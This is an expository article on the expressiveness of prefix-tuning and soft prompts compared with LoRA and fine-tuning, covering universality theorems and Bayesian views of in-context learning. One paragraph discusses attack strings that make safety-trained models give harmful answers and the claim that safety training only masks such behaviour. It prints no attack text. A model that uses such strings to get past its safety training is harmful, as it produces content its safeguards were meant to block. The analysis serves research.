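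The attention patterns fit the theory. As the pretrained model began its answer, it attended most to the smallest digits. Full fine-tuning reversed this pattern, while the prefix left it in place. But full fine-tuning trained every weight in the model, while prefix-tuning trained a single vector. The score also counted only completely correct sequences, so it would miss partial progress. And because the model was pretrained on only one task, its feed-forward part was not trained to respond to a bias by performing a different one.

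The next model had one layer and four heads and learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two. Each task made up a quarter of the training data, and nothing in the input indicated which one to do. Without adaptation, the model scored between 22% and 25% on each task. Prefixes trained for the individual tasks raised these scores to 95%, 90%, 95% and 98%, and each prefix reduced the scores on the other three tasks to 1% or less.

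This is a clear case of elicitation, because the prefix only had to select among computations that the model was already carrying out. The pretrained model already gave each task about a quarter of the probability, so 16 independent samples would contain the right answer about 99% of the time. Its heads had also specialised: some attended to the digits in order, and others attended first to the smallest or the largest.

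Petrov and colleagues found direct signs of that choice in the attention layer's output vectors at the last input position, just before the answer begins. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task when prefixes were used, but had no visible relation to the task the model then performed when there was no prefix. They think it likely that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel and stores them in different parts of the vector, while the prefix's bias affects another part that determines which answer the feed-forward layer selects.

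A prefix can do more than select one of the trained tasks, however. Petrov and colleagues trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks, then trained ten-vector prefixes for two tasks it had never seen. One was to sort the digits in ascending order and add one to each, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 3, 4. The other, the double histogram, was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 1, 3, 5 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The model scored 0% on both without a prefix. With one, it averaged 93% on sorting and adding but only 1% on the double histogram over three runs.

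A transformer with two layers and two heads can solve the double histogram task exactly, so the task is not hard in general. But it requires finding equal digits and counting them, which none of the training tasks involved. The result for sorting and adding resembles the earlier case of the French invoice, where a model had two skills but rarely combined them. The combined ability was absent by the sampling criterion, although its parts were present by the mechanism criterion. Petrov and colleagues say the prefix learned a new task by combining old skills. So even in their experiments, a small context-based change could get a model to combine skills it had not been combining.

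### From one layer to the next

The ratio result requires the content vectors entering a layer to be the same with and without the prefix. This is true of the lowest layer that has a prefix. In higher layers, the content vectors include the bias added below, so their queries and keys are different and the attention ratios can change.

Petrov and colleagues analysed this effect in a simplified two-layer model with no feed-forward part, residual connections or normalisation between the layers. Let $\mu$ be the value of a one-vector prefix in the first layer, and let $H$ now belong to the second. Inserting the biased outputs of the first layer into the second layer's score gives four terms:

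$$o'_i H o'^{\top}_j = (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\, o_i H o_j^\top + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\, \mu H o_j^\top + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\, o_i H \mu^\top + \lambda_i\lambda_j\, \mu H \mu^\top$$

The first term is the pretrained score, scaled down, and the others come from the prefix. Suppose the prefix takes the same share $\lambda$ at every position. The last two terms then do not depend on $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The second term remains, and it raises or lowers each position's score according to the content there.

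Suppose a query's second-layer attention shares were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the prefix, and the prefix takes 0.4 of the attention in the layer below. The pretrained scores then shrink to 0.36 of their original size. If the product $\mu H o_j^\top$, after the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is 4 for the third position and 0 for the other two, the new shares are about 0.27, 0.22 and 0.51, so the third position goes from having the least attention to having the most.

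This preference is the same for every query, which can explain why the double histogram is difficult. A head that finds equal digits must score a pair highly when its members match. For two different digits $a$ and $b$, the scores of $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ must add up to more than those of $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$. If the prefix adds only a number that depends on the query plus a number that depends on the other position, it changes both sums by the same amount. It can favour certain digits for every query, but it cannot create a preference for matches. A change to $H$ can create one, because the term it adds depends on the two positions jointly.

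But this restriction holds strictly only when $\lambda$ is constant. Petrov and colleagues say that the second and third terms each depend on one position. That is true of the vector products in those terms, but not of the factors in front. Since $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ vary with the content, their product depends on both positions. The prefix can therefore create some new relations between positions, although a one-vector prefix can do so only through a single number per position. Longer prefixes, feed-forward layers and additional attention layers make the possible effects more complicated.

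For deeper networks, Petrov and colleagues give a structural argument, not a proof. Only the prefix vectors in a prefixed transformer are trainable, and each interacts with a content position through a single attention score per head. Information moves between content positions only through frozen weights. They therefore expect the network to learn new tasks inefficiently. They also give an extreme example in which a frozen feed-forward layer erases all information about the input, so no prefix can restore it. But prefixes can be very powerful with other frozen weights, and the same paper constructs transformers in which one trained vector determines the response to any input.

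### The same number of trained values

To test whether prefix-tuning failed on the double histogram because it trained too few numbers, Petrov and colleagues compared it with a LoRA update that trained exactly as many. They first trained a model with four layers and four heads on the same four tasks, then adapted it to the double histogram with a rank-1 LoRA update and, separately, with a prefix of 12 vectors. The LoRA update reached 92%, while the prefix scored 0%.

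The number of trained values therefore does not explain the failure in this model. But the result also weakens the explanation based on attention within a layer, because Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward parts. Every query and key matrix stayed frozen, so the first layer's attention pattern did not change. LoRA could change attention only in later layers, by changing the vectors they receive. A prefix changes attention in the same way above its lowest layer.

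The difference must lie in how freely each method can alter those vectors. The change from a rank-1 update to a feed-forward matrix can depend on anything in the vector at a position, and the next nonlinearity can make that change more varied. A prefix shrinks the head's output and adds a mixture of fixed values. He et al. had already found that where a method makes its change matters a great deal. Prefixes modify only the outputs of attention heads, while adapters can also modify feed-forward outputs.

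Petrov and colleagues weakened their conclusion between the two versions of the paper. In the 2023 abstract, they wrote that soft prompts and prefixes are "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and "cannot learn" new tasks that require new attention patterns. In the 2024 conference version, they changed these phrases to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to learn". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because they had mostly studied toy problems and left the question of how far the limits apply to large pretrained models to future work.

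### Attention patterns in large models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, trained prefixes for the chat version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights and for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion, using comments labelled with emotions. They then took the attention patterns from the final layer, removed the prefix positions, and rescaled the remaining shares to add up to one. If the one-layer result held throughout the network, these patterns would have matched those of the original models, but Wang and colleagues report that they differed significantly.

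Wang and colleagues' heatmaps are direct but limited evidence that attention ratios can change in a deep model. The researchers compared heatmaps for one example from each of two datasets and did not measure the size of the change. They also compared the internal vectors at the 18th layer of Qwen2.5 before and after adaptation, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical sets of vectors. The score was 0.88 for a 16-vector prefix, 0.82 for 32 vectors and 0.80 for 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. They treat these scores as an approximate measure of change in attention patterns. But a prefix can shift the internal vectors a long way through the bias alone, without changing any attention ratio, so the scores are weak evidence of changes in attention.

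In this comparison, the prefixes changed the model's internal vectors far more than LoRA did. This is evidence against Li and Liang's suggestion that prefix-tuning needs few parameters because it keeps the pretrained model as intact as possible.

The heatmaps do not contradict the derivation, since the final layer lies far above the lowest prefix. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that, for a fixed query and fixed content, a prefix preserves the attention ratios within a layer, but that those ratios match the pretrained ones only at the lowest layer with a prefix. They conclude, "No network-level impossibility follows." Their technical report has not been peer reviewed, but this part relies only on the algebra above.

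Only the premise about a single layer and the formula for the head's output hold in full. The step to deep networks holds only as a tendency, which the double-histogram experiment supports for small models. The claim that a new task requires new attention within a layer is false as a general rule, because a model learned the double histogram through LoRA without any change to its query or key matrices.

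Li and colleagues also prove a result that bears on whether prefixes are strictly weaker than weight changes. Suppose the content is a single token with vector $x$. An ordinary head without a prefix must give that token all its attention, so its output is the value $xW_v$, possibly with a constant added. However one sets the weights, this is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. With a one-vector prefix, the output is

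$$(1 - \lambda(x))\,xW_v + \lambda(x)\,\mu$$

The share $\lambda(x)$ generally changes with $x$, so the output no longer has that simple form. A prefix can therefore make a head compute something that no retraining of that head alone could reproduce. Fine-tuning can reorder attention, which a prefix cannot do, so within a single head each method can do something the other can't. It is an open question whether changes elsewhere in a fully fine-tuned network could always imitate the prefix.

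### A different explanation for weak results

Wang and colleagues offer another reason why prefixes perform poorly in large models, which is that the prefix and the input compete for attention in the same softmax. If the prefix takes a large share, the head loses much of the information about the input, but with a small share the prefix has little effect. If all positions had equal scores, a 32-vector prefix would take half the attention from a 32-token input but only about 1% from a 3,200-token input. Training can compensate by giving the prefix's keys higher scores, but a fixed set of keys will have trouble keeping a suitable share across inputs of very different lengths.

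Their proposed method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, moves the added term outside the softmax:

$$o'_i = o_i + \phi(q_i)\,M$$

Here $M$ is a trained matrix and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function of the query. The original output is not scaled down, however long the input is. The added term depends on the query and can point in many more directions than a short prefix allows.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on labelling emotions, classifying encyclopedia articles by topic, and answering questions about dates. They trained on one example per category (28, 14 and 6 examples respectively) and averaged the accuracy over five training sets. The prefix had 32 vectors and the LoRA updates had rank 64.

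| Model and task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, emotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 45.2% |
| LLaMA-2, topics | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA-2, dates | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5, emotions | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, topics | 82.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5, dates | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% |

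PrefixMemory-Tuning leaves $o_i$ unchanged, so at the lowest adapted layer it preserves the pretrained attention shares exactly. Like a prefix, it cannot redirect attention within that layer, yet it beat LoRA in all six comparisons. This limit is therefore unlikely to be what held prefix-tuning back on these tasks.

The results are weaker support for the explanation based on competition in the softmax. PrefixMemory-Tuning both removes the competition and adds a flexible trained matrix, and either change could account for the gain. Wang and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say they have not thoroughly tested its design choices individually. They also report a single constant learning rate, so poor training may explain some of the prefix's low scores. On the date questions, which had six possible answers, the LLaMA-2 prefix did only slightly better than the 17% expected from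 guessing.

Such low scores matter for how evaluators interpret a failed adaptation. Petrov and colleagues suggested using prefix-tuning to test a model's skills. If prefix-tuning fails on a task, they reasoned, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. The LLaMA-2 model would have failed this test on the date questions. But a LoRA update reached 67.4% after training on six examples, which are too few to teach a model how calendars work. The model probably had most of the skill already, and the prefix did not bring it out.

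Attackers have found strings of text that make safety-trained models produce harmful answers. From this, Petrov and colleagues concluded that if prompts cannot teach new behaviour, the models must have had the harmful behaviour all along, and safety training only masked it. The one-layer result does not establish this, because it does not limit how much information a prompt can bring in. The conclusion is still plausible for a short attack string, since a few dozen tokens cannot contain the knowledge in a long and detailed answer, but it does not extend to a prompt as long as a textbook. Petrov and colleagues nevertheless predicted that even many example translations in a prompt would not enable a model to translate into a language it had never seen.

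## When a prompt can make a fixed network compute anything

Petrov and colleagues doubted that a prompt could teach a fixed model a completely new task, but they also proved that a single trained vector can make a fixed transformer carry out any mapping from an input token to an output token. Others have proved broader results. These theorems are consistent with the limits on prefixes because nearly all of them concern networks with weights chosen so that prompts can control them. They still show that training even a single vector can teach a frozen network something.

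### A whole table in one vector

Suppose a network has a vocabulary of three symbols, A, B and C, numbered 1, 2 and 3. A user enters one symbol and the network outputs one. Each of the three inputs has three possible outputs, so there are 27 possible mappings. A hard prompt of one token has three possible values, so it can bring out at most three of the 27 mappings from a fixed network.

Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer that can produce all 27 when a single soft-prompt vector, which they call a virtual token, comes before the input. The vector lists the answers in order, each divided by the size of the vocabulary. For the mapping that sends A to C, B to A and C to C, it is

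$$s = \left(\tfrac{3}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{3}{3}\right) \approx (1,\ 0.33,\ 1)$$

The frozen weights then only have to read out one entry. A simplified version uses the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Let $e$ be a vector with a 1 at the position of the input symbol $x$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(s_j + e_j - 1) = s_x$$

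For the input B, the three terms are 0, 0.33 and 0. Their sum multiplied by 3 is 1, the number of the symbol A. The transformer in the proof needs only one attention layer with two heads and a three-layer feed-forward part. With $V$ symbols it can produce all $V^V$ mappings, while a single hard token allows at most $V$. Longer answers require more virtual tokens, and longer inputs require a deeper network.

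The weights contain only a procedure for looking up an entry, and none of the 27 mappings. This is teaching, because the vector supplies the whole mapping, much as a prompt could supply all the answers to an exam.

It is also less compact than "one token" suggests, because the vector needs one entry for each symbol in the vocabulary. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and specifying an arbitrary mapping from tokens to tokens takes about 479,000 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds only 65,536 bits, so one such vector could not encode every mapping, whatever the network's weights were.

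Petrov and colleagues also tested a real model, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. When they prompted it with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it gave 24,426 different completions. By varying one virtual token instead, they found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens. The search was not exhaustive, so the true number could be much higher, but there are about $10^{45}$ possible sequences of that length. A virtual token can therefore produce more outputs than the real tokens did, but these results don't suggest that it can produce any sequence.

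### Universal networks

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved a universality result for continuous functions instead of tables of symbols. They considered functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another and whose output changes at most $L$ times as much as the input. For any $L$ and any permitted average error $\varepsilon$, they proved that

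$$\exists\, g\ \ \exists\, m_p\ \ \forall f\ \ \exists\, P: \quad \text{error}\big(g([P, \cdot]),\, f\big) \le \varepsilon$$

In words, there is a transformer $g$ that can approximate every function $f$ of this kind when given a soft prompt $P$ chosen for that $f$, and the prompt length $m_p$ is the same for every $f$.

The proof rounds inputs, outputs and prompts to a grid. If the input and output are each a single number rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, there are $4^4 = 256$ possible functions. A prompt with four positions, each holding one of the same four values, also has 256 possible versions, so each function can have its own prompt. Wang and colleagues then build a network that takes a prompt and an input and returns the output of that prompt's function. Some feed-forward layers round the numbers, attention layers give each combination of prompt and input a unique code, and other feed-forward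 layers convert the code into the output.

The prompts in this scheme quickly become very long. For inputs of $m$ tokens with $d$ numbers each and a grid spacing of $\delta$, giving every grid function its own prompt takes $m\,\delta^{-dm}$ prompt tokens. With three input tokens of two numbers each and a spacing of 0.1, this comes to three million tokens.

Selecting one of this network's 256 functions takes 8 bits, the same amount of information as writing out the function's table of four two-bit values. So although the network seems to be a perfect case of elicitation, with every function already in its weights and a prompt that only selects one, it has no more ability at any particular task than UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, had on its exam.

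Later proofs reduced the size of the network or changed what the prompt contains. Petrov and colleagues proved in 2024 that a network with one attention head is enough when a prefix controls it. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that the network's depth in this proof grows in proportion to sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) treats the prompt as the description of a small neural network, which the transformer runs. The prompt needs fewer tokens if the transformer's first layer has a specially designed activation function.

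Hu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar universality result and constructed a transformer that can memorise any finite dataset through its prompt. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that this construction would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorise just two input-output pairs with vectors of 768 numbers, even with a permitted error about as large as the vectors themselves. That figure comes from one method of proof, and a better construction might need a far shorter prompt.

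Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed that prompting is Turing complete: with the right prompt, a suitably constructed transformer can compute anything that a computer program can. No maximum prompt length is enough for every computable function, because there are infinitely many such functions and only finitely many hard prompts up to any given length. The prompt has to contain the program. An ordinary processor can likewise play chess once someone loads a chess program, but loading the program doesn't bring out a latent skill at chess.

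### The order of the quantifiers

Each of these theorems shows that some network exists for which every function has a suitable prompt. It does not follow that every function has a suitable prompt for a particular pretrained language model. For example, a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output whatever the prompt.

Meyer and colleagues list Petrov and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, among the studies that construct artificial weights to suit prompting and do not describe the models people use. The paper's title makes this easy to miss. Pretraining could in principle produce weights like these, but none of the proofs shows that it does.

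Wang and colleagues also proved that prompting can fail on a more ordinary network. For a given single-layer transformer, they built a two-example dataset that no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce. The two inputs have different first tokens but the same last token, $x_0$, at which the network must give different outputs.

The formula for a head's output with a prefix explains the failure. Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the head's original outputs at $x_0$ in the two sequences. With a prompt they become

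$$o'_1 = (1-\lambda_1)\,o_1 + \lambda_1 b, \qquad o'_2 = (1-\lambda_2)\,o_2 + \lambda_2 b$$

The vector $b$ is the average of the prompt's values, weighted by attention. It is the same for both sequences because the query comes from the same token. Suppose the head has to turn $(0,0,1,0)$ into $(1,0,0,0)$ in the first sequence, and $(0,0,0,1)$ into $(0,1,0,0)$ in the second. The prompt would have to add $(1,\,0,\,-(1-\lambda_1),\,0)$ in the first and $(0,\,1,\,0,\,-(1-\lambda_2))$ in the second. Both would have to be multiples of $b$, which is impossible because they point in different directions. A longer prompt changes $b$, but $b$ is still the same for both sequences. The full proof also covers the feed-forward part, provided only a limited range of vectors can lead to each required output.

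Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three such datasets with vectors of ten numbers. Beyond a certain length, adding prompt tokens stopped reducing the error. Fine-tuning the feed-forward part or applying a rank-2 LoRA update brought the error almost to zero. However, they proved this failure only for one layer, and they describe an extension to several layers as a critical next step. These results don't establish that prompting a deep pretrained model is universal, or that it fails in this way.

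### What holds for any transformer

Meyer and colleagues instead fix an arbitrary transformer and ask how much a prompt can make it memorise. They prove that the number of input-output pairs it can reliably memorise grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt divided by the length of a pair. They also prove that this number has a cap that depends on the weights and on how large the prompt's vectors may be. Beyond the cap, the share of possible answer sets that prompts can produce shrinks exponentially with the number of pairs, however long the prompts are.

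The proofs use the fact that, for inputs of limited size, a transformer can magnify differences only by a limited factor. Two prompts that are similar enough therefore lead to almost the same output, which limits how many different behaviours prompts can produce. This is compatible with the universality theorems, because in those theorems the network changes whenever the permitted error gets smaller. The limit means that no fixed model can be taught an unlimited number of behaviours through its context. But for a large model, the limit could be far above anything a user would try to put in a prompt.

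Yu and colleagues had shown that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard. They also prove that deciding whether a suitable one exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Their proof converts a standard logic puzzle into a transformer and a question, so that a prompt works only if it solves the puzzle. This worst-case result doesn't establish how hard the search is for a typical model and task.

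Yu and colleagues also show that a hard prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the model's average loss per token, because the prompt's influence fades as the answer gets longer. From this, they conclude that short prompts do little to help a transformer with long tasks that it cannot already do.

However, a short prompt can make a long answer much more probable while barely improving the average loss per token. Suppose a short instruction saves 10 bits of loss at the start of a 1,000-token answer, perhaps by specifying which language to write in, and saves nothing after that. The average improves by only 0.01 bits per token, but the whole answer becomes 1,024 times as probable. The theorem therefore allows short prompts to elicit long answers, but it limits how much of a long answer's detail they can supply. This fits the claim that short prompts mostly elicit.

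At the other extreme, a hard prompt can be so much longer than the answer that the question barely affects the model's output. Yu and colleagues prove that the model then gives a particular answer nearly the same probability for any two questions with the same length and last token. If 16 such questions have 16 different answers, each longer than its question, the average loss cannot fall much below $\ln 16$, the loss from guessing among the 16 answers at random.

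The length at which a prompt becomes harmful depends on the network. If a question token's attention score is 10 higher than that of each prompt token, it gets as much attention as about 22,000 prompt tokens together, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. A prompt as long as a textbook may therefore still be harmless in a real model. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's length can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues prove this only for some transformers and tasks.

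### Networks that have learned nothing

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study a single attention layer whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. They prove that, with probability one over the weights, soft prompts can make the layer approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. This time, the result does not depend on a specially chosen network. Since the layer has no skills from pretraining, prompts can do more than bring out such skills, at least in this simple architecture.

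The prompt works by storing examples. Given known points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with values $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a standard statistical method estimates the value at a new point $x$ as a weighted average in which nearby examples count most:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\big)\, y_i}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\big)}$$

The number $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With values of 0 at $x = 0$ and 10 at $x = 1$, and $h = 0.5$, the estimate at $x = 0.8$ is about 7.7.

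An attention head also computes an average with exponential weights. Hsu and Lai therefore choose one prompt vector per example, so that the vector's attention score reflects how close the query is to $x_i$ and its value is $y_i$. These requirements form a small set of linear equations, which almost always has a solution when the network's weights are random. Adding a constant to the prompt vectors' scores makes the query's attention to itself negligible.

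Hsu and Lai calculate the prompt vectors directly instead of training them, and improving accuracy takes many more vectors. For a sufficiently smooth function of one variable, 1,000 times as many vectors reduce the squared error by a factor of about 100. With ten variables, a million times as many reduce it only by a factor of about ten. The result does not conflict with the cap that Meyer and colleagues proved for vectors of limited size, because the vectors here have to get larger as their number grows. It also does not conflict with the two-example failure, because each query here is a single token, so two different queries cannot share their last token.

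All of this network's information about the function comes from the prompt, and the random layer only compares and averages. The prompt therefore teaches the network without changing its weights, but this requires one vector for every example.

Hsu and Lai also cite experiments in which researchers trained parts of otherwise random transformers. Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and found that this was enough for some nontrivial tasks. That method changes the model's weights and is not especially small, since 50,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each make 205 million trained values. Wang and Lin (2025) used soft prompts alone and found that randomly initialised transformers could effectively memorise finite datasets. Memorising a dataset is easier than learning a rule that works on new sentences, where the results look quite different.

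In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained prefixes for five tasks on the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million weights, and on a copy with randomly reset weights. They used prefixes of 200 positions for the first three tasks in the table below and 20 for the other two. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Task | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | Most common label |
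|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.28% | 13.14% | 12.58% |
| Types of phrase | 86.66% | 35.98% | 35.66% |
| Types of name | 93.81% | 15.91% | 15.91% |
| Roles in a sentence | 85.46% | 33.36% | 33.36% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.54% | 78.33% | 78.33% |

On the random network, the prefixes learned little more than which label was most common. A small classifier trained on the network's internal vectors reached 47.89% on parts of speech, so the vectors did contain usable information. The prefixes may have failed because no prefix could use that information, or because training did not find one that could. Li and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, and a proof that a good prompt exists does not guarantee that training will find it.

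Another experiment in the same paper shows why more evidence is needed to conclude that the prefixes elicited knowledge of grammar from the pretrained model. Li and colleagues gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, so the correct answers had nothing to do with English grammar. A prefix on the pretrained model still reached 74.48% accuracy, compared with 6.58% for always guessing the most common tag. A prefix on the random network reached only 7.66%.

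Pretraining cannot have taught the model these tags, so the prefix must have supplied them. It was large enough to do so, since a prefix of 200 positions in this model has about 3.7 million numbers, roughly 3% of the model's number of weights, and a random choice among 48 tags takes only 5.6 bits per word. The pretrained model must still have contributed something, presumably a reliable way of recognising words, because the prefix did worse on the random network.

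### Few trained numbers, therefore elicitation?

The random tags show that an adaptation with few trained numbers doesn't necessarily just elicit an existing ability. They also show the limits of using a random network as a control. If an adaptation fails on a random network and succeeds on a pretrained one, pretraining contributed something the adaptation needed, but the adaptation could still have supplied a part of the task that the pretrained network lacked.

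For the inference to work, the adaptation must be too small to hold the answers, and its size in bits matters more than its number of trained values. Yu and colleagues prove that for some transformers and sets of questions, even a 47-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 can fit a random sample of 100 questions, with a 95% chance that its success rate is at least 95 percentage points lower on the whole set than on the sample. A test on new questions would expose such a prompt, but not the prefix with the random tags, because the same words recur in new sentences. A 20-token instruction carries at most about 312 bits, enough for the random tags of only about 55 words. The case for elicitation is therefore much stronger when such an instruction lets a model tag thousands of words it was given no examples of.

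## Prompting as inference about which task is meant

A 20-token instruction can show that the user wants parts of speech tagged, but it is too short to explain how to tag them. In the Bayesian account of prompting, a model learns to make predictions for many tasks by pretraining on many kinds of text, and the prompt is evidence about which task applies.

### A weighted average of tasks

Suppose half of a network's training sequences record tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the other half record tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The sequences aren't labelled by coin. Among the sequences that begin with heads, 80% come from the second coin, so the next toss is heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. A network that minimises its prediction error must therefore learn to predict a 68% chance of heads after one head. After two heads, the best prediction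 is about 76%. The prediction changes because the second head adds evidence about the coin, while the network's weights stay the same.

For a prompt $s$, a continuation $x$ and possible tasks $\tau$, the general formula is

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid s)\,P(x \mid \tau, s), \qquad P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

The prior $P(\tau)$ is the task's share of the pretraining data, and the posterior $P(\tau \mid s)$ is the task's weight given the prompt. With a continuous range of tasks, an integral replaces the sum. Genewein and colleagues explain that pretraining leads towards this predictor because any other predictor has a higher average loss. The difference in loss is the KL divergence between the two, which is zero only if they agree. A real network matches the formula only if it is expressive enough and training fully converges.

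The evidence from several examples multiplies. If each example is four times as probable under one task as under the alternatives, ten examples raise that task's probability from a prior of one in a million to about one half, since $4^{10}$ is roughly a million.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued early on that few-shot prompting works this way. They call the hidden variable a concept, a pattern that runs through a whole document. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, a model that has inferred the biography pattern will continue with "Polish". The model learned Curie's nationality during pretraining and uses the examples to identify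 the pattern.

Few-shot prompts are odd text, however, because a biography does not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the right concept as the number of examples grows, if each example provides more evidence for that concept than the odd transitions between examples provide against it. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those in pretraining and that the pretraining text came from hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move between hidden states and emit a token from each.

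To test the theory, they trained small networks on about 10 million artificial tokens generated from five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt, a 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time and a 16-layer one 85%. Few-shot prompting failed when the pretraining data contained only one concept or had random transitions between tokens. It also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, so the networks could use examples to select a concept they had been trained on, but not to learn a new one.

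### When a prompt can be optimal

Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked when a prompted model can predict a target task as well as the best possible predictor for that task. By their account, an ideal Bayesian predictor can do so if the target is a single task with positive weight in pretraining. Some long enough sequence of ordinary tokens then shifts nearly all the weight to the target.

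In their main example, pretraining covers coins of every bias, where the bias $\theta$ is the probability of heads, and all biases are equally likely. A prompt of $L$ tosses with $h$ heads has probability $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{L-h}$ under a given coin. Averaging over the coins gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid s) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{L-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{L-h}\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{L+2}$$

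This formula is known as Laplace's rule. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. Six tosses without a head give a prediction of 0.125, and six with one head give 0.25, so no prompt of six tosses gives 0.2. But the expected log loss on the next toss is only about 0.01 bits higher when predicting 0.25 than when predicting 0.2, compared with about 0.28 bits higher for the unprompted model's prediction of 0.5.

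A prompt of three tails gives a predicted probability of heads of exactly 0.2, but it is not optimal either. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 0.33, whereas someone who knew the coin's bias would still predict 0.2. A prompt of 998 tosses with 199 heads also gives 0.2, and after another head the prediction is still only 0.201. An optimal prompt must therefore contain enough evidence that later tosses barely change the prediction.

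The prompt that best identifies a task can be unlike a typical sample of it. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), from the same group, searched every possible prompt up to a fixed length. In one case, the pretraining data contained only coins with a 0.2 or 0.7 probability of heads, and the best prompt for the 0.7 coin was all heads. Ten heads favour that coin by about 276,000 to 1, while a typical prompt of seven heads and three tails favours it by only 339 to 1. A user who didn't know what the pretraining data contained would have little reason to try all heads.

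### Two limits

The first limit applies when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose each target sequence comes from a single coin, which is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. A prompt would have to convey to a model pretrained on all biases that only 0.2 and 0.8 are possible. The table compares the best predictor for this target with the pretrained model, first without a prompt and then after a prompt of three heads and three tails.

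| New tosses seen | Best predictor for the two coins | All-bias model, no prompt | All-bias model, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Six heads, four tails | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

After six heads and four tails, the best predictor favours the 0.8 coin by 16 to 1. The unprompted model infers from the same tosses that the coin is nearly fair. The balanced prompt makes the prediction slightly worse, because the prompt is itself evidence for a fair coin.

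No other run of tosses can solve the problem, because the posterior can have only one peak and the target has two. The all-bias prior is flat, and each toss multiplies it by either $\theta$ or $1-\theta$. These functions are all log-concave (their logarithms never curve upwards), and so is any product of them. The posterior's variance is also too small after six tosses, at most 0.028, compared with 0.09 for the two-coin target and 0.083 for the flat prior.

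The first limit depends on the prior. If pretraining had contained only coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both at equal weight. An unusual prompt can also widen the range of plausible tasks. Suppose 99% of the pretraining sequences come from a fair coin and 1% from a coin that never lands heads. A prompt of seven tails raises the second coin's weight to about 56%, so both coins are now plausible. Genewein and colleagues also consider an idealised predictor whose prior covers all computable patterns. A prompt can steer this predictor to approximate any computable target, but the prompt may have to be very long, and it is an open problem whether short prompts could do the same.

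The second limit concerns substantially novel tasks, which require behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture. In the formula, a task with a prior weight of zero keeps that weight whatever the prompt. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2137 is not novel in this sense, even if that bias never came up in pretraining, because the model has learned to handle any bias. Genewein and colleagues connect this limit with Petrov and colleagues' double-histogram result. But the prefix that got a model to sort digits and add one to each produced behaviour that no average over the four trained tasks could produce. Real networks can recombine what they have learned in ways that the formula does not cover, because it treats each trained task as a single unit.

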